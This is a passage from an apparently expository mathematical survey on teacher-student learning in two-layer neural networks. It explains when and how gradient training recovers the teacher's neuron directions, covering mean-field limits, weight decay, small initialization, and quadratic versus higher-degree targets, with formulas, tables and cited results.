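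Let $u$ be a neuron's direction, with its output weight included as an extra coordinate, and let $J(u)$ be the slope of the loss when one adds a tiny neuron there. The overall length $r$ of a neuron in direction $u$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-2r\,J(u).$$

A distribution is optimal if $J$ is zero wherever there are neurons and is not negative anywhere else. At any other resting point, $J$ is negative in some region without neurons. If even a few neurons were in that region, they would grow exponentially and the student would leave the resting point. An infinitely wide student that starts with neurons in every direction always has some there, because the flow moves neurons continuously and never leaves a direction empty. So if training converges, it must converge to the best possible fit.

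The minimum that Zimmermann and colleagues found at every width does not contradict the theorem, because the student's neurons occupy only three directions at that minimum. The theorem applies only at infinite width, assumes that training converges, and does not bound how long this takes. It also needs extra assumptions for ReLU, because ReLU is not differentiable at zero. It guarantees a perfect fit, but not that the student's neurons align with the teacher's.

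### What happened at widths 5 to 1,000

Bach and Chizat tested the idea on a teacher with four ReLU neurons and two-dimensional Gaussian inputs. They started the student neurons on the unit circle and trained them on fresh examples with small steps.

| Student neurons | Average spacing at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72° | may miss the best fit |
| 20 | 18° | reached the best fit |
| 100 | 3.6° | every neuron reached a teacher neuron |
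| 1,000 | 0.36° | every neuron reached a teacher neuron |

Five neurons can represent the teacher, so the difficulty at that width is in training. Bach and Chizat leave open why training succeeds with as few as 20 neurons.

Bach and Chizat also point out that recovering the teacher neurons is sufficient for an optimal fit but not necessary. For example, a student of width 100 or 1,000 could add two neurons that together compute $u\cdot x$ and two more that together compute $-u\cdot x$, for any direction $u$, without changing its output. Training did not produce such extra neurons, even though they used no weight decay in the experiment. The alignment at these widths is therefore more than their theorem guarantees.

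Two dimensions are unusually favorable, since in 100 dimensions the closest of 1,000 random neurons is typically still about 71 degrees from a given teacher direction. Bach and Chizat ran a second experiment in 100 dimensions, with ten teacher neurons and 30 repetitions per width. The success rate rose quickly toward 1 as the width increased beyond ten, so training does not seem to require anything close to full coverage. But they counted a run as successful if its loss fell below 0.001, which constrains the angles only loosely. Two student neurons that together fit a teacher neuron of unit length can tilt more than 10 degrees to either side of it and still meet that threshold.

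### Finding the subspace in one step

Zhou and Ge prove that a student of finite width recovers the teacher's directions under a specially designed training procedure. Their teacher is a sum of $M$ ReLU neurons with output weights of either sign, plus a linear term and a constant. The student has $K$ ReLU neurons and its own trainable linear term and constant. Training minimizes the population loss plus weight decay.

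Before training, they subtract the average label and the best linear fit from the labels. Otherwise the degree-1 part of the labels would pull every neuron along the same line, as it pulled two small neurons to the bisector. This common pull would outweigh the degree-2 pull, which differs between neurons but is about $\sqrt d$ times weaker at random initialization.

The student starts with pairs of neurons that have equal input weights and opposite output weights, so its output is zero. Zhou and Ge then take a single gradient step, with the learning rate and the weight decay both set to 1. With these values, the weight decay cancels the old input weights exactly and only the gradient remains. To leading order, the new input weights are

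$$w_j^{\text{new}}\approx C\,a_j\,H\,\frac{w_j}{\|w_j\|},\qquad H=\sum_{i=1}^{M}a_i^*\,v_iv_i^{\mathsf T},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The matrix $H$ removes everything outside the span of the teacher directions. One step therefore takes the neurons from random directions in the whole input space to random directions in the teacher's subspace. Zhou and Ge adapt this idea from 2022 work by Damian and colleagues.

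For two perpendicular teacher neurons with output weights of 1, $H$ projects each student neuron onto the teacher's plane. The neurons then point all around the plane, with no preference for $v_1$ or $v_2$, so the student recovers the teacher's subspace but not its directions.

The step works only if the degree-2 part of the labels involves the whole subspace, so Zhou and Ge assume that $H$ has full rank there. This assumption fails for a teacher with four directions in a plane, 45 degrees apart, and output weights $1,-1,1,-1$. Their contributions to $H$ cancel completely, and the plane first appears in the degree-4 part of the labels.

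The proof also requires at least one neuron within a small angle $\varepsilon_0$ of every teacher line. This takes $(1/\varepsilon_0)^{O(r)}$ neurons, where $r$ is the dimension of the subspace. A random direction comes within 10 degrees of a given line with probability 1/9 in two dimensions, 1/66 in three, and about one in 27 million in ten dimensions. The guarantee is therefore useful only for targets that depend on very few directions.

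### From the subspace to the directions

Zhou and Ge next freeze the hidden neurons' directions and fit the output weights, the linear term and the constant by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty on the total mass $\sum_j|a_j|\,\|w_j\|$. This problem is similar to the lasso in statistics, and it is convex, so it has no spurious minima. The penalty concentrates most of the mass in neurons that lie near teacher directions. They then rescale each neuron so that $|a_j|=\|w_j\|$, which does not change its output.

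This convex step replaces the part of training that nobody can yet analyze. Zhou and Ge state that proving convergence between the early and final stages, when both layers are trained together, is an open problem.

In the last stage, gradient descent trains both layers with weight decay. Each time training nearly converges, the procedure halves the weight decay and continues. In the limit, every student neuron either points along a teacher direction or has weights of zero, and every teacher direction has student neurons along it. A neuron pointing in exactly the opposite direction also counts, because the student's linear term can correct for the reversal.

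Zhou and Ge need the large width only to get the loss low enough for the final stage, which works for any student at least as wide as the teacher. They also assume a minimum angle between the teacher lines, and the constants get worse as this angle shrinks.

The proof requires a step size below $\lambda^{12}/d^3$, up to constants, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay and $d$ is the number of input dimensions. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $d=100$, that is $10^{-18}$. The theorem shows that gradient descent can find the directions late in training, but it gives little indication of how long this takes in practice.

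### Why weight decay penalizes unaligned neurons

Weight decay adds $\frac\lambda2\sum_j(a_j^2+\|w_j\|^2)$ to the loss. For a neuron with a given mass, its term in this sum is smallest when $|a_j|=\|w_j\|$, where it contributes $\lambda$ times the mass to the loss. Weight decay in effect penalizes the student's total mass. This discourages pairs of neurons with the same direction and opposite output weights, which cancel each other and which training would otherwise not shrink.

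It also discourages neurons between the teacher directions. Zhou and Ge prove this with a tool called a dual certificate. Consider the ReLU with its constant and linear parts removed, $\tilde\sigma$, and suppose there is a function $g(x)$ whose correlation with a neuron in direction $u$,

$$\eta(u)=\mathbb E\big[g(x)\,\tilde\sigma(u\cdot x)\big],$$

has the value $+1$ or $-1$ at each teacher direction, matching the sign of the output weight, and satisfies $|\eta(u)|\le1-\rho\,\delta^2$ elsewhere. Here $\delta$ is the angle to the nearest teacher line and $\rho$ is a positive constant. If the student fits the teacher, both have the same correlation with $g$. For the teacher it is $\sum_i|a_i^*|$, and for the student it is at most $\sum_jp_j(1-\rho\,\delta_j^2)$, where $p_j$ is the mass of neuron $j$. Therefore

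$$\sum_jp_j\ \ge\ \sum_i|a_i^*|+\rho\sum_jp_j\,\delta_j^2.$$

The student's mass is at least the teacher's, and every unaligned neuron raises this lower bound. For two perpendicular teacher neurons, one can choose $g$ so that $\eta=\cos^2(2\theta)$ in their plane, where $\theta$ is the angle from $v_1$. This function is 1 at both teacher directions and 0 halfway between them, so a neuron at 45 degrees raises the bound by its full mass.

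An approximate fit adds an error term to the inequality, but weight decay still matters because small tilts barely change the loss. As with the linear target, if two student neurons share a teacher direction and tilt away from it by a small angle $\delta$ to opposite sides, the loss rises by only $\delta^3/(6\pi)$. The two neurons then need a total mass of $1/\cos\delta$ instead of 1, which raises the weight decay penalty by about $\lambda\delta^2/2$. The increase in the penalty is larger than the increase in the loss when $\delta$ is below about $3\pi\lambda$ radians, which is about half a degree for $\lambda=0.001$.

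Weight decay also makes the student's output too small. For one ReLU student neuron and one teacher neuron, the best mass is $1-2\lambda$ instead of 1. Zhou and Ge therefore reduce $\lambda$ toward zero. They cannot reduce it too quickly, because their bound on the total unaligned mass, weighted by $\delta_j^2$, is a constant times $\zeta/\lambda$. Here $\zeta$ is the gap between the current penalized loss and the lowest achievable one. Training has to make $\zeta$ much smaller than $\lambda$ before each reduction.

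### Alignment without weight decay

With the linear target, small initial weights led to alignment without weight decay. For nonlinear teachers, the available guarantees without weight decay either apply only near the end of training or require strong assumptions about the start of training.

Zhou, Ge and Jin study the late stage of training for their absolute-value networks, in which zero loss implies alignment up to sign. They prove that once the loss $L$ is below a threshold, the length of the gradient is at least a constant times $L$, so gradient descent cannot stall before reaching zero loss. The threshold depends on the teacher but not on the student's width.

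Getting below the threshold is the hard part. If the neurons start in random directions and least squares sets their lengths, the width their proof requires is exponential in the input dimension $d$. Estimating the teacher's subspace first and starting the neurons inside it makes the required width exponential only in the number of teacher neurons.

Tian (2020), in *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension*, does not need Gaussian inputs. Suppose the gradient is zero at every single input in an open region around the origin. Tian proves that some student neuron then lies on the same line as a given teacher neuron if three conditions hold:

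- No two teacher neurons lie on one line.
- The teacher neuron's crease passes through the region.
- Some student neuron is active along part of that crease, and its output weights are not perpendicular to the teacher neuron's output weights. (With a single output, this just means that both weights are nonzero.)

As with the linear target, the argument uses creases. If the student's error is zero on both sides of a teacher neuron's crease, a student neuron must have a crease there too. By the same reasoning, if a student neuron shares no line with a teacher neuron or another student neuron, and enough other student neurons are active along its crease, its output weight must be zero, so removing the neuron doesn't change the output.

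For a network with one output, a zero gradient at every input means the error is zero wherever a neuron with nonzero output weight is active. Tian's theorem therefore mostly describes what a perfect fit implies, not whether training reaches one. It also doesn't distinguish a direction from its opposite, so the reversed student in the 120-degree example satisfies it. The 60-degree student of the linear target is not a counterexample, because $v$ and $-v$ lie on one line.

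Tian also proves an approximate version for finite datasets, using extra copies of each example shifted slightly along every coordinate axis. The theorem requires a smaller gradient to guarantee recovery of teacher neurons with smaller output weights, so its guarantee covers strong teacher neurons first. In experiments with 20 teacher neurons, students matched the strong ones quickly and took far longer to match the weak ones. Students as wide as the teacher got stuck even after long training, and wider students matched more teacher neurons. With ten teacher neurons and up to 100 student neurons, the student neurons that matched no teacher neuron well had small output weights. Tian measured matches by the correlation between the neurons' activity, not by angles.

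Zhu, Liu and Cevher (*How Gradient Descent Balances Features*, 2025) try to cover more of training. They consider perpendicular ReLU teacher neurons of equal length and very small initial student weights. They assume that each student neuron starts clearly less than 90 degrees from one teacher neuron and almost exactly 90 degrees from the others, and that each teacher neuron has a similar number of student neurons assigned to it. According to their theorem, the student neurons first turn toward their assigned teacher neurons, then grow, and finally converge to them, with similar lengths among those assigned to the same teacher neuron.

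The assumption already determines which student neuron goes where, and a random start in high dimensions does not satisfy it. More seriously, small student neurons turn toward the average of the teacher directions, as they did with two teacher neurons, and even one that starts exactly along $v_1$ turns away from it. So with more than one teacher neuron, the first phase cannot happen as Zhu and colleagues describe it.

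Training could still end with the right directions, because neurons that have gathered at the average can separate later. In simulations with two or four teacher neurons and 12 to 40 student neurons, Zhu and colleagues report that the student neurons aligned with the teacher neurons. But their theorem is not good evidence that wide students generally align without weight decay.

### What small initial weights select

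Chistikov, Englert and Lazić (2023), in *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network*, study a student of any width that learns a single teacher neuron from a finite dataset by gradient flow, without weight decay. They assume that every training input is correlated with the teacher neuron. From small initial weights, the student reaches zero loss and is biased toward weights of minimal rank, meaning that its weight vectors span as few dimensions as possible. They show that the minimal-rank solution can differ from the one weight decay selects, which has the smallest sum of squared weights.

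Small initial weights can also undo the advantage of width. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword*, analyze how small neurons gather around a few directions early in training. This makes the solution simpler, but the student no longer has the neurons in every direction that the mean-field argument relies on. They give an example dataset on which this causes an overparameterized student to end at a spurious stationary point.

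### Wider students converge more slowly

With one teacher neuron, all student neurons have the same direction to find. *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) proves that a ReLU student of any width, started from small random weights, succeeds with high probability. The loss falls exponentially with time $t$ when the student has one neuron, but only like $1/t^3$ when it has two or more.

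The reason is the insensitivity of the loss to balanced tilts. For a single student neuron of the right length, the loss grows like $\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the angle to the teacher neuron, so the pull back to the teacher direction is proportional to $\delta$. For two equal student neurons tilted to opposite sides, the loss grows like $\delta^3$ and the pull is proportional to $\delta^2$. From the exact gradient, the angles change at the rates

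$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx-\frac{\delta}{2}\ \text{ (one student neuron)},\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx-\frac{\delta^2}{\pi}\ \text{ (two student neurons)}.$$

With two student neurons, the angle shrinks like $\pi/t$, so the loss shrinks like $1/t^3$. Reducing the angle from 0.1 to 0.001 radians takes about 9 units of time with one student neuron and about 3,100 with two. Xu and Du prove that the slowdown affects almost every random start. In their proof, the differences between the student neurons' components perpendicular to the teacher direction shrink no faster than $1/t$.

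Weight decay speeds up this last stage because its pull on those perpendicular components does not fade as the angle shrinks. With $\lambda=0.01$ on the hidden weights, the same reduction takes about 320 units of time, but the student's output ends about 1 percent too small.

The slowdown matters to anyone who interprets the neurons of a wide student. The angle is proportional to the cube root of the loss, so a thousandfold reduction in loss shrinks the angle only tenfold. Even at a loss of $10^{-6}$, two student neurons that share a teacher neuron can each be 1.5 degrees from the teacher's direction.

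### Weights outside the teacher's subspace

If the teacher depends on only one direction among a thousand, a random student neuron's weight vector lies almost entirely in directions that don't affect the target. Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, study what online training does to this irrelevant part. In their setting, the width and the number of examples grow in proportion to the input dimension. They divide the student's output by its width and apply weight decay only to the output weights.

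Each training example pushes all neurons along the same random vector, the part of the input outside the teacher's subspace. The size of each neuron's push depends on the error, its output weight and whether it is active, and these pushes follow a pattern that depends on the teacher. The irrelevant parts of different neurons therefore become correlated, so the noise they add to the output no longer averages out over many neurons, as independent noise would.

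In a simulation with 1,000 input dimensions, 1,000 ReLU student neurons and 2,000 examples, the strongest shared pattern accounted for only 5.5 percent of the neurons' average squared length outside the teacher's subspace, but it was 40 percent as large as their average squared length inside the subspace. These figures imply that only about 12 percent of the neurons' total squared length was in the subspace by then.

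Demir and Doğan then trained a student with 300 neurons in 300 dimensions, with a single teacher direction, while keeping the directions of the irrelevant parts fixed. This student had a lower test error than one trained normally. Freezing the hidden layer after one large step gave a higher error than normal training, and never training it gave the highest. A further simplified student with 301 trainable parameters instead of 90,300 did about as well as the one with fixed irrelevant directions.

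The comparison does not prove that the shared pattern caused the extra error, because fixing the directions also prevented the irrelevant parts from growing longer, as Demir and Doğan acknowledge. Their theory also assumes a smooth, bounded activation function instead of ReLU. The intervention requires knowing the teacher's subspace in advance, so it is a diagnostic tool rather than a training method.

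## Quadratic targets and targets of higher order

When the teacher has three or more perpendicular neurons, a ReLU student can recover their individual directions only because ReLU's Hermite expansion has terms of degree 4 and above. A purely quadratic activation function has no such terms, so rotating the teacher neurons among themselves leaves the labels unchanged. No student can then recover the individual directions from the labels, whatever its width, initialization or dataset.

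### Quadratic neurons can rotate freely

Let $\sigma(z)=z^2$ and let every output weight be 1. The student then computes

$$f(x)=\sum_j (w_j\cdot x)^2=x^{\mathsf T}\Big(\sum_j w_jw_j^{\mathsf T}\Big)x.$$

The labels determine the matrix $\sum_i v_iv_i^{\mathsf T}$ and nothing else about the teacher neurons. Any rotation that mixes the student's weight vectors among themselves leaves the student's matrix, and so its function, unchanged.

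Take two perpendicular teacher neurons, $v_1=(1,0)$ and $v_2=(0,1)$, and rotate both by 45 degrees to get the student

$$w_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1),\qquad w_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1).$$

The student's output is $\frac12(x_1+x_2)^2+\frac12(x_1-x_2)^2=x_1^2+x_2^2$, the same as the teacher's, so the loss is zero. But the best overlap between any student neuron and any teacher neuron is 0.71. Ignoring sign gave the student a perfect score in the 120-degree example, but it makes no difference here because each student neuron is 45 degrees from the nearest teacher line.

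The student's directions can be further from the teacher's when the teacher has more neurons. With four perpendicular teacher neurons, a student also fits exactly if its neurons are $\frac12(1,1,1,1)$ and the three vectors obtained by giving two of the last three entries a minus sign. Every student neuron is then 60 degrees from every teacher line, an overlap of 0.5. With 16 teacher neurons, a similar construction gives overlaps of 0.25.

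If the teacher neurons have different output weights, the matrix $\sum_i a_i^*v_iv_i^{\mathsf T}$ has distinct eigenvalues, so someone who knows that the teacher neurons are perpendicular can recover their directions from the labels as its eigenvectors. The student's neurons still need not point along these directions. For example, a student with weight vectors $\frac{1}{\sqrt2}(2,1)$ and $\frac{1}{\sqrt2}(2,-1)$ fits the target $4x_1^2+x_2^2$ exactly, but both vectors are about 27 degrees from $v_1$ and more than 60 degrees from $v_2$.

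### How training picks one exact fit

A quadratic student has a continuum of exact fits, so the path of training determines which one it reaches. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies this with $M$ perpendicular teacher neurons and $K$ student neurons. Each network averages its squared neurons instead of adding them. Each training step uses one fresh example, and the loss is the squared error without the factor ½.

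For small learning rates, the overlap equations of Saad and Solla become

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=c\,R-\frac{8}{K^2}\,QR,\qquad \frac{dQ}{dt}=a\,Q+\frac{16}{KM}\,RR^{\mathsf T}-\frac{16}{K^2}\,Q^2,$$

where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of examples divided by $d$. The numbers $c$ and $a$ depend only on the student's total squared length. In simulations with 10,000 input dimensions, six student neurons and three teacher neurons, the overlaps closely followed these equations.

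The lengths of the student neurons change first. If the neurons start perpendicular to each other with length 1, each squared length quickly falls to $K/(K+2)$, which is 0.75 for six neurons. This length is a compromise. Longer neurons would match the teacher's average output better but would add more noise, because they still point in irrelevant directions. In this example the loss falls only from 1.00 to 0.92, while always predicting the average label would give a loss of 0.67.

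During the plateau that follows, every student-teacher overlap grows at the same exponential rate, $8/(KM)$. The neurons turn toward the teacher's subspace, but a neuron that starts with twice as much overlap with $v_1$ as with $v_2$ keeps that ratio. The loss surface is also nearly flat. In the example above, it curves downward in only 18 of the 60,000 directions in which the weights can move.

Extra student neurons hardly shorten the plateau. Bocchi and colleagues found numerically that the best learning rate is proportional to $K$, which cancels the $K$ in the growth rate. Starting from the plateau, with initial overlaps of typical size $\epsilon$, the average relative reduction in loss is then

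$$\frac{4\epsilon^2\,\big(e^{16t/M}-1\big)}{1+2/M-K/(K+2)}.$$

Width appears only in the denominator of this formula. With three teacher neurons and $\epsilon=0.01$, extending the formula to the point where the loss has halved suggests that even an infinitely wide student would take about 7 percent less time than a three-neuron student.

After the plateau, the loss drops to zero. For six student neurons and three teacher neurons, the exact fits form a 12-dimensional surface. Bocchi and colleagues find that training ends at the fit closest to the initial weights. The matrix

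$$S=R\,(R^{\mathsf T}R)^{-1/2}$$

stays constant during training, and the final overlaps are $\sqrt{K/M}\,S$. Suppose there are two neurons in each network, and the first student neuron starts with overlaps of 0.02 and 0.01, the second with 0 and 0.01. The formula gives final overlaps of 0.95 and 0.32 for the first neuron, and −0.32 and 0.95 for the second. Each ends 18 degrees from a teacher direction.

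Bocchi and colleagues argue that $S$ is constant by assuming that $Q$ keeps the eigenvectors of the initial $RR^{\mathsf T}$, and they support this assumption with numerical evidence. The assumption is unnecessary if the student neurons start perpendicular and equal in length. The initial $R$ has the singular value decomposition $UDV^{\mathsf T}$, where $D$ is diagonal and positive and the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors. For these neurons, the two equations change only $D$ and the eigenvalues of $Q$, so $S=UV^{\mathsf T}$ throughout.

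The exact fit closest to the random start does not necessarily recover the teacher's directions well. In 10,000 dimensions, all exact fits are almost equally far from the start. In the six-neuron example, their squared distances differ by only about 3 percent. The random initial overlaps also favor no particular rotation, so with two neurons in each network, the final angle to the nearest teacher line is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 45 degrees. About 22 percent of students end within 10 degrees of the teacher's lines by chance.

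### Why higher orders fix the directions

The degree-3 part of a neuron with unit weight vector $w$ depends on the array $w\otimes w\otimes w$, whose entry in position $(a,b,c)$ is $w_aw_bw_c$. A student matches the degree-3 part of a target only if the sum of these arrays over its neurons equals the teacher's sum. The student rotated by 45 degrees fails this condition because its sum has entries of 0.71 in positions that mix the first and second coordinates, where the teacher's sum has zeros. Its degree-3 loss is 1.29 times that of a student that outputs zero.

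For perpendicular directions, the sum of arrays determines the individual vectors. Multiply the array by some vector $y$ along one of its three axes, which turns it into a matrix:

$$\sum_i v_i\otimes v_i\otimes v_i\ \longrightarrow\ \sum_i (v_i\cdot y)\,v_iv_i^{\mathsf T}.$$

For almost every choice of $y$, the numbers $v_i\cdot y$ are all different. The matrix's eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are then the teacher directions, up to sign, and the array also determines the signs. In effect, the third axis gives the teacher neurons unequal weights, just as unequal weights made the directions identifiable for $4x_1^2+x_2^2$.

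This argument compares two sets of perpendicular vectors, so it does not cover a wide student whose neurons overlap. At degree 4, a different argument works for any width if the output weights are non-negative. Let the student neurons have unit directions $u_j$ and masses $p_j$. If the degree-4 arrays agree, then

$$\sum_j p_j\Big(1-\sum_i (u_j\cdot v_i)^4\Big)=0.$$

No bracket is negative, so each active neuron's bracket must be zero, which requires $u_j$ to equal some $v_i$ or $-v_i$. At degree 2, the corresponding bracket, $1-\sum_i(u_j\cdot v_i)^2$, is zero for every direction in the teacher's subspace, which is the same rotational ambiguity as before.

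### How a small head start grows

That the target determines the directions does not mean that gradient descent finds them. The usual analysis starts from the correlation loss, which ignores interactions between student neurons. For a target of pure degree $k$ and a unit-length neuron, the overlap $m_i$ with teacher direction $v_i$ grows early in training at the rate

$$\frac{dm_i}{dt}=\kappa\,m_i^{k-1},$$

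where $\kappa$ depends on the strength of the target. At degree 2 all overlaps grow in proportion, as on the plateau of the quadratic network. At higher degrees, a larger overlap also has a higher relative growth rate, so its lead widens. The table shows the smaller of two overlaps at the moment when the larger one reaches 0.5, ignoring the effect of keeping the neuron's length fixed.

| Degree | Starting from 0.011 and 0.010 | Starting from 0.020 and 0.010 |
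|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.012 |

At degree 3, even a 10 percent lead is enough for one direction to clearly dominate. This takes a while to become visible, because the leading overlap in the first column stays below 0.1 for 91 percent of this time.

Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu (2024) prove in *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* that gradient flow takes such a neuron exactly to the teacher direction that was nearest at the start, provided the teacher directions are perpendicular, the target has pure degree 3 or more, and the initial overlaps are positive. They show that the difference between the largest overlap and any other never shrinks. The neuron could also come to rest at the normalized average of several teacher directions, but only if it started with exactly equal overlaps, which has probability zero for a random start.

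### From one neuron to many teacher directions

In *Learning sum of diverse features*, Oko, Song and colleagues (2024) use this mechanism to prove a guarantee for online training. Their target is a sum of $M$ polynomials, each applied to the input's projection onto its own direction. The directions are nearly perpendicular, $M$ can be as large as about $\sqrt d$, and every polynomial has the same information exponent $k\ge3$. The training method does not require knowledge of the polynomials. It first updates the hidden neurons' weight vectors using the correlation loss, rescaling them to length 1 after each step, and then fits the output weights.

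The proof follows a neuron through these steps:

1. **A head start.** At random initialization all overlaps are about $d^{-1/2}$. Some neurons nevertheless have an overlap with one direction that exceeds their other overlaps by a comparable amount.
2. **Amplification.** The largest overlap grows slowly for most of the time and then shoots up, as in the equation above. When it reaches a small constant, the others are still smaller by a factor of at least about $\sqrt M$.
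3. **Locking on.** As the neuron aligns, the pull from its own direction weakens, because a unit vector has less room left to turn. The pulls from the other directions are no longer negligible by comparison. Because the directions are nearly perpendicular, these pulls remain weak enough for the overlap to continue to $1-\varepsilon$.

Every teacher direction needs neurons with a suitable head start, which determines the width. Oko and colleagues require about $M^{C+1/2}/\varepsilon$ student neurons, where $\varepsilon$ is now the final prediction error and

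$$C=\Big(\frac{\text{largest strength}}{\text{smallest strength}}\Big)^{2/(k-2)}.$$

The strength of a direction is the size of its degree-$k$ coefficient. If all strengths are equal, the width grows like $M^{1.5}$. If one direction is half as strong as another and $k=3$, the exponent rises from 1.5 to 4.5. This is because a neuron must start with twice as much overlap with the weak direction as with the strong one to align with the weak one, and few random neurons do.

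Oko and colleagues trained 8,192 ReLU neurons on a target with 16 perpendicular directions in 64 dimensions, each contributing a degree-3 Hermite polynomial. After a million steps, some neurons pointed almost exactly along one of these directions, while none did in a comparison network in the lazy regime. The neurons had random biases (constants added before the activation function), which matter because ReLU without a bias has no degree-3 Hermite component.

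Far fewer neurons are enough if the strengths are equal and the student has the teacher's activation function. Each random neuron is then equally likely to start nearest to any of the $M$ directions, so covering all of them is an instance of the coupon collector's problem. Şimşek and colleagues show that slightly more than $M\ln M$ neurons suffice with high probability. For ten teacher directions, 10 student neurons would leave an average of 3.5 directions without a neuron, 23 would leave 0.9, and 46 would leave 0.08.

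The squared loss can compensate for an unlucky initialization. Şimşek and colleagues give an example with two teacher directions and ten student neurons, all of which start nearer to the first direction. With the correlation loss, all ten neurons move to the first direction. With the squared loss, the neurons repel each other and some move to the second direction.

### Teacher directions that are too close together

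Higher orders do not always overcome the tendency of neurons to gather at the average. Şimşek and colleagues consider $M$ teacher directions with the same positive overlap $\beta$ between every pair, and a target of pure degree $k$. Under the correlation loss, the average direction changes from a saddle to a local minimum when $\beta$ exceeds

$$\beta_c=\frac{k-2}{M+k-2}.$$

With two teacher directions, the average becomes a local minimum when their overlap exceeds 1/3 at degree 3 (an angle of 71 degrees) or 1/2 at degree 4 (60 degrees). With 100 teacher directions at degree 3, the threshold is about 0.01, so even directions 0.6 degrees short of perpendicular make the average a local minimum. Not every starting point leads to this minimum, and for two directions, neurons begin to converge to the average at a slightly different overlap. But in simulations, the correlation loss failed to separate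 directions that were too close.

With two ReLU teacher neurons, the bisector attracted all the student neurons even when the teachers were 90 degrees apart, because ReLU has a degree-1 part. Removing the lowest degrees therefore makes separation easier, but it makes the initial search much longer. Şimşek and colleagues prove that gradient flow needs a time of order $d^{k/2-1}$ to reach appreciable overlap with the subspace for $k\ge3$, compared with $\log d$ for $k=2$. Ignoring constants, in 10,000 dimensions these times are about 9 for degree 2, 100 for degree 3 and 10,000 for degree 4.

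### Directions of different strength

A wide range of strengths makes learning under the correlation loss inefficient because strong directions keep attracting neurons even after the student has learned them. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, show that the squared loss avoids this problem. Their student trains both layers simultaneously from tiny initial weights, with each neuron's output weight tied to its squared length. Once a neuron has aligned with a teacher direction and grown to the right size, that part of the target disappears from the error and no longer attracts other neurons.

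The theorem covers perpendicular teacher directions and even activation functions whose lowest degree $k$ is at least 4. A neuron with initial overlap $m_0$ recovers a direction with output weight $a$ after about

$$\frac{1}{k(k-2)\,c_k^2\,\eta\,a\,m_0^{k-2}}$$

steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c_k$ the Hermite coefficient. The change is abrupt: slightly before this time the neuron is still tiny and nearly perpendicular to the teacher direction, and slightly after it both its direction and its size are almost right. To recover the first $M'$ directions in this way, the student needs only about $M'\log M'$ neurons. Each of these directions gets one neuron, and the unused neurons stay close to zero. This is direction recovery in the full sense, without weight decay.

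Weak directions take longer to learn, and missing them adds little to the loss. Suppose 100 teacher neurons have output weights proportional to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. The student takes roughly ten times as long to learn the tenth direction as the first. Once it has learned the first ten, only about 5 percent of the initial loss remains, although 90 directions are still unrecovered. Each neuron aligns with its direction suddenly, but over the whole of training these many abrupt changes add up to a smooth loss curve that falls roughly like $1/t$.

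### Targets that mix orders

A network can learn the subspace quickly from the target's degree-2 part, but it needs higher-degree parts to separate the directions, and the search is slow if it relies on those alone. When the target has both, the network can find the subspace quickly and also separate the directions. Ren and Lee (2024) prove this in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* for perpendicular teacher directions of equal strength and an activation function with a degree-2 part, no degree-1 part, and further parts starting at degree $k\ge3$.

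At first the degree-2 part dominates. It multiplies all of a neuron's overlaps with the teacher directions by the same factor, so the neuron turns into the subspace without losing its head start. For the ratio of two squared overlaps, Ren and Lee derive

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{m_1^2}{m_2^2}=2k\,\big(m_1^{k-2}-m_2^{k-2}\big)\,\frac{m_1^2}{m_2^2}$$

for a target with parts of degree 2 and $k$ only, each with coefficient 1. The degree-2 part has canceled out completely. While the overlaps are small, the right-hand side is tiny and the ratio hardly changes.

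By the end of this stage, the largest overlap has grown from about $d^{-1/2}$ to about $M^{-1/2}$. The degree-$k$ part then increases this overlap until the neuron aligns with a teacher direction. Because this growth starts from a much larger overlap, it takes a time of order $M^{k/2-1}$ instead of $d^{k/2-1}$. The table compares the number of examples that online training needs, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The last column uses 10,000 input dimensions, 100 teacher directions and $k=4$.

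| Target | What training finds | Examples | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 2 only | the subspace | $dM$ | $10^6$ |
| Degree $k$ and above | the directions | $Md^{k-1}$ | $10^{14}$ |
| Degree 2, then $k$ and above | the subspace, then the directions | $dM^{k-1}$ | $10^{10}$ |

In this illustration, adding a degree-2 part reduces the number of examples needed to find the directions by a factor of 10,000, even though that part contains no information about which directions they are. The information exponent does not distinguish the mixed target from the purely quadratic one, since it is 2 for both. These counts are for training that uses each example once. For many targets, reusing examples can greatly reduce the number needed for the initial search.

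The result depends on the directions having equal strengths. If one is stronger than the others, the degree-2 part makes the neurons' overlaps with it grow faster, and under the correlation loss all the neurons collapse onto it. Ren and Lee name the need for equal strengths and perpendicular directions as a main limitation.

### The same order with ordinary initial weights

These analyses either use the correlation loss or start with tiny weights, so the student's output hardly affects early training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) drop both simplifications in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, using the squared loss and initial weight vectors of length about 1, along with weight decay. They assume that the activation function is even, for example $|z|$, and that the $M$ teacher directions are perpendicular and equally strong. The result also covers ReLU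 students in which every neuron starts with a partner that points the opposite way.

Because the activation function is even, the loss has only terms of even degree. Zhou and colleagues prove that the student reduces these terms in order of increasing degree. It fits the average label (degree 0) in a time of order $1/M$, the subspace (degree 2) in a time of order 1, and the individual directions (degree 4 and above) in a time of order $M$, up to logarithmic factors.

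The neurons do not simply grow from small beginnings, as they do with tiny initial weights. Fitting the average label fixes the student's total mass, so from then on one part of the student can gain mass only if another loses it. Mass first moves from irrelevant directions into the teacher's subspace. Within the subspace, the neurons with the largest head starts then align with teacher directions and take over the mass of the rest. If $p$ is the favored mass and $q$ the competing mass, rescaled so that a complete fit has $p=1$, their ratio follows

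$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac qp=-\kappa\,(1-p),$$

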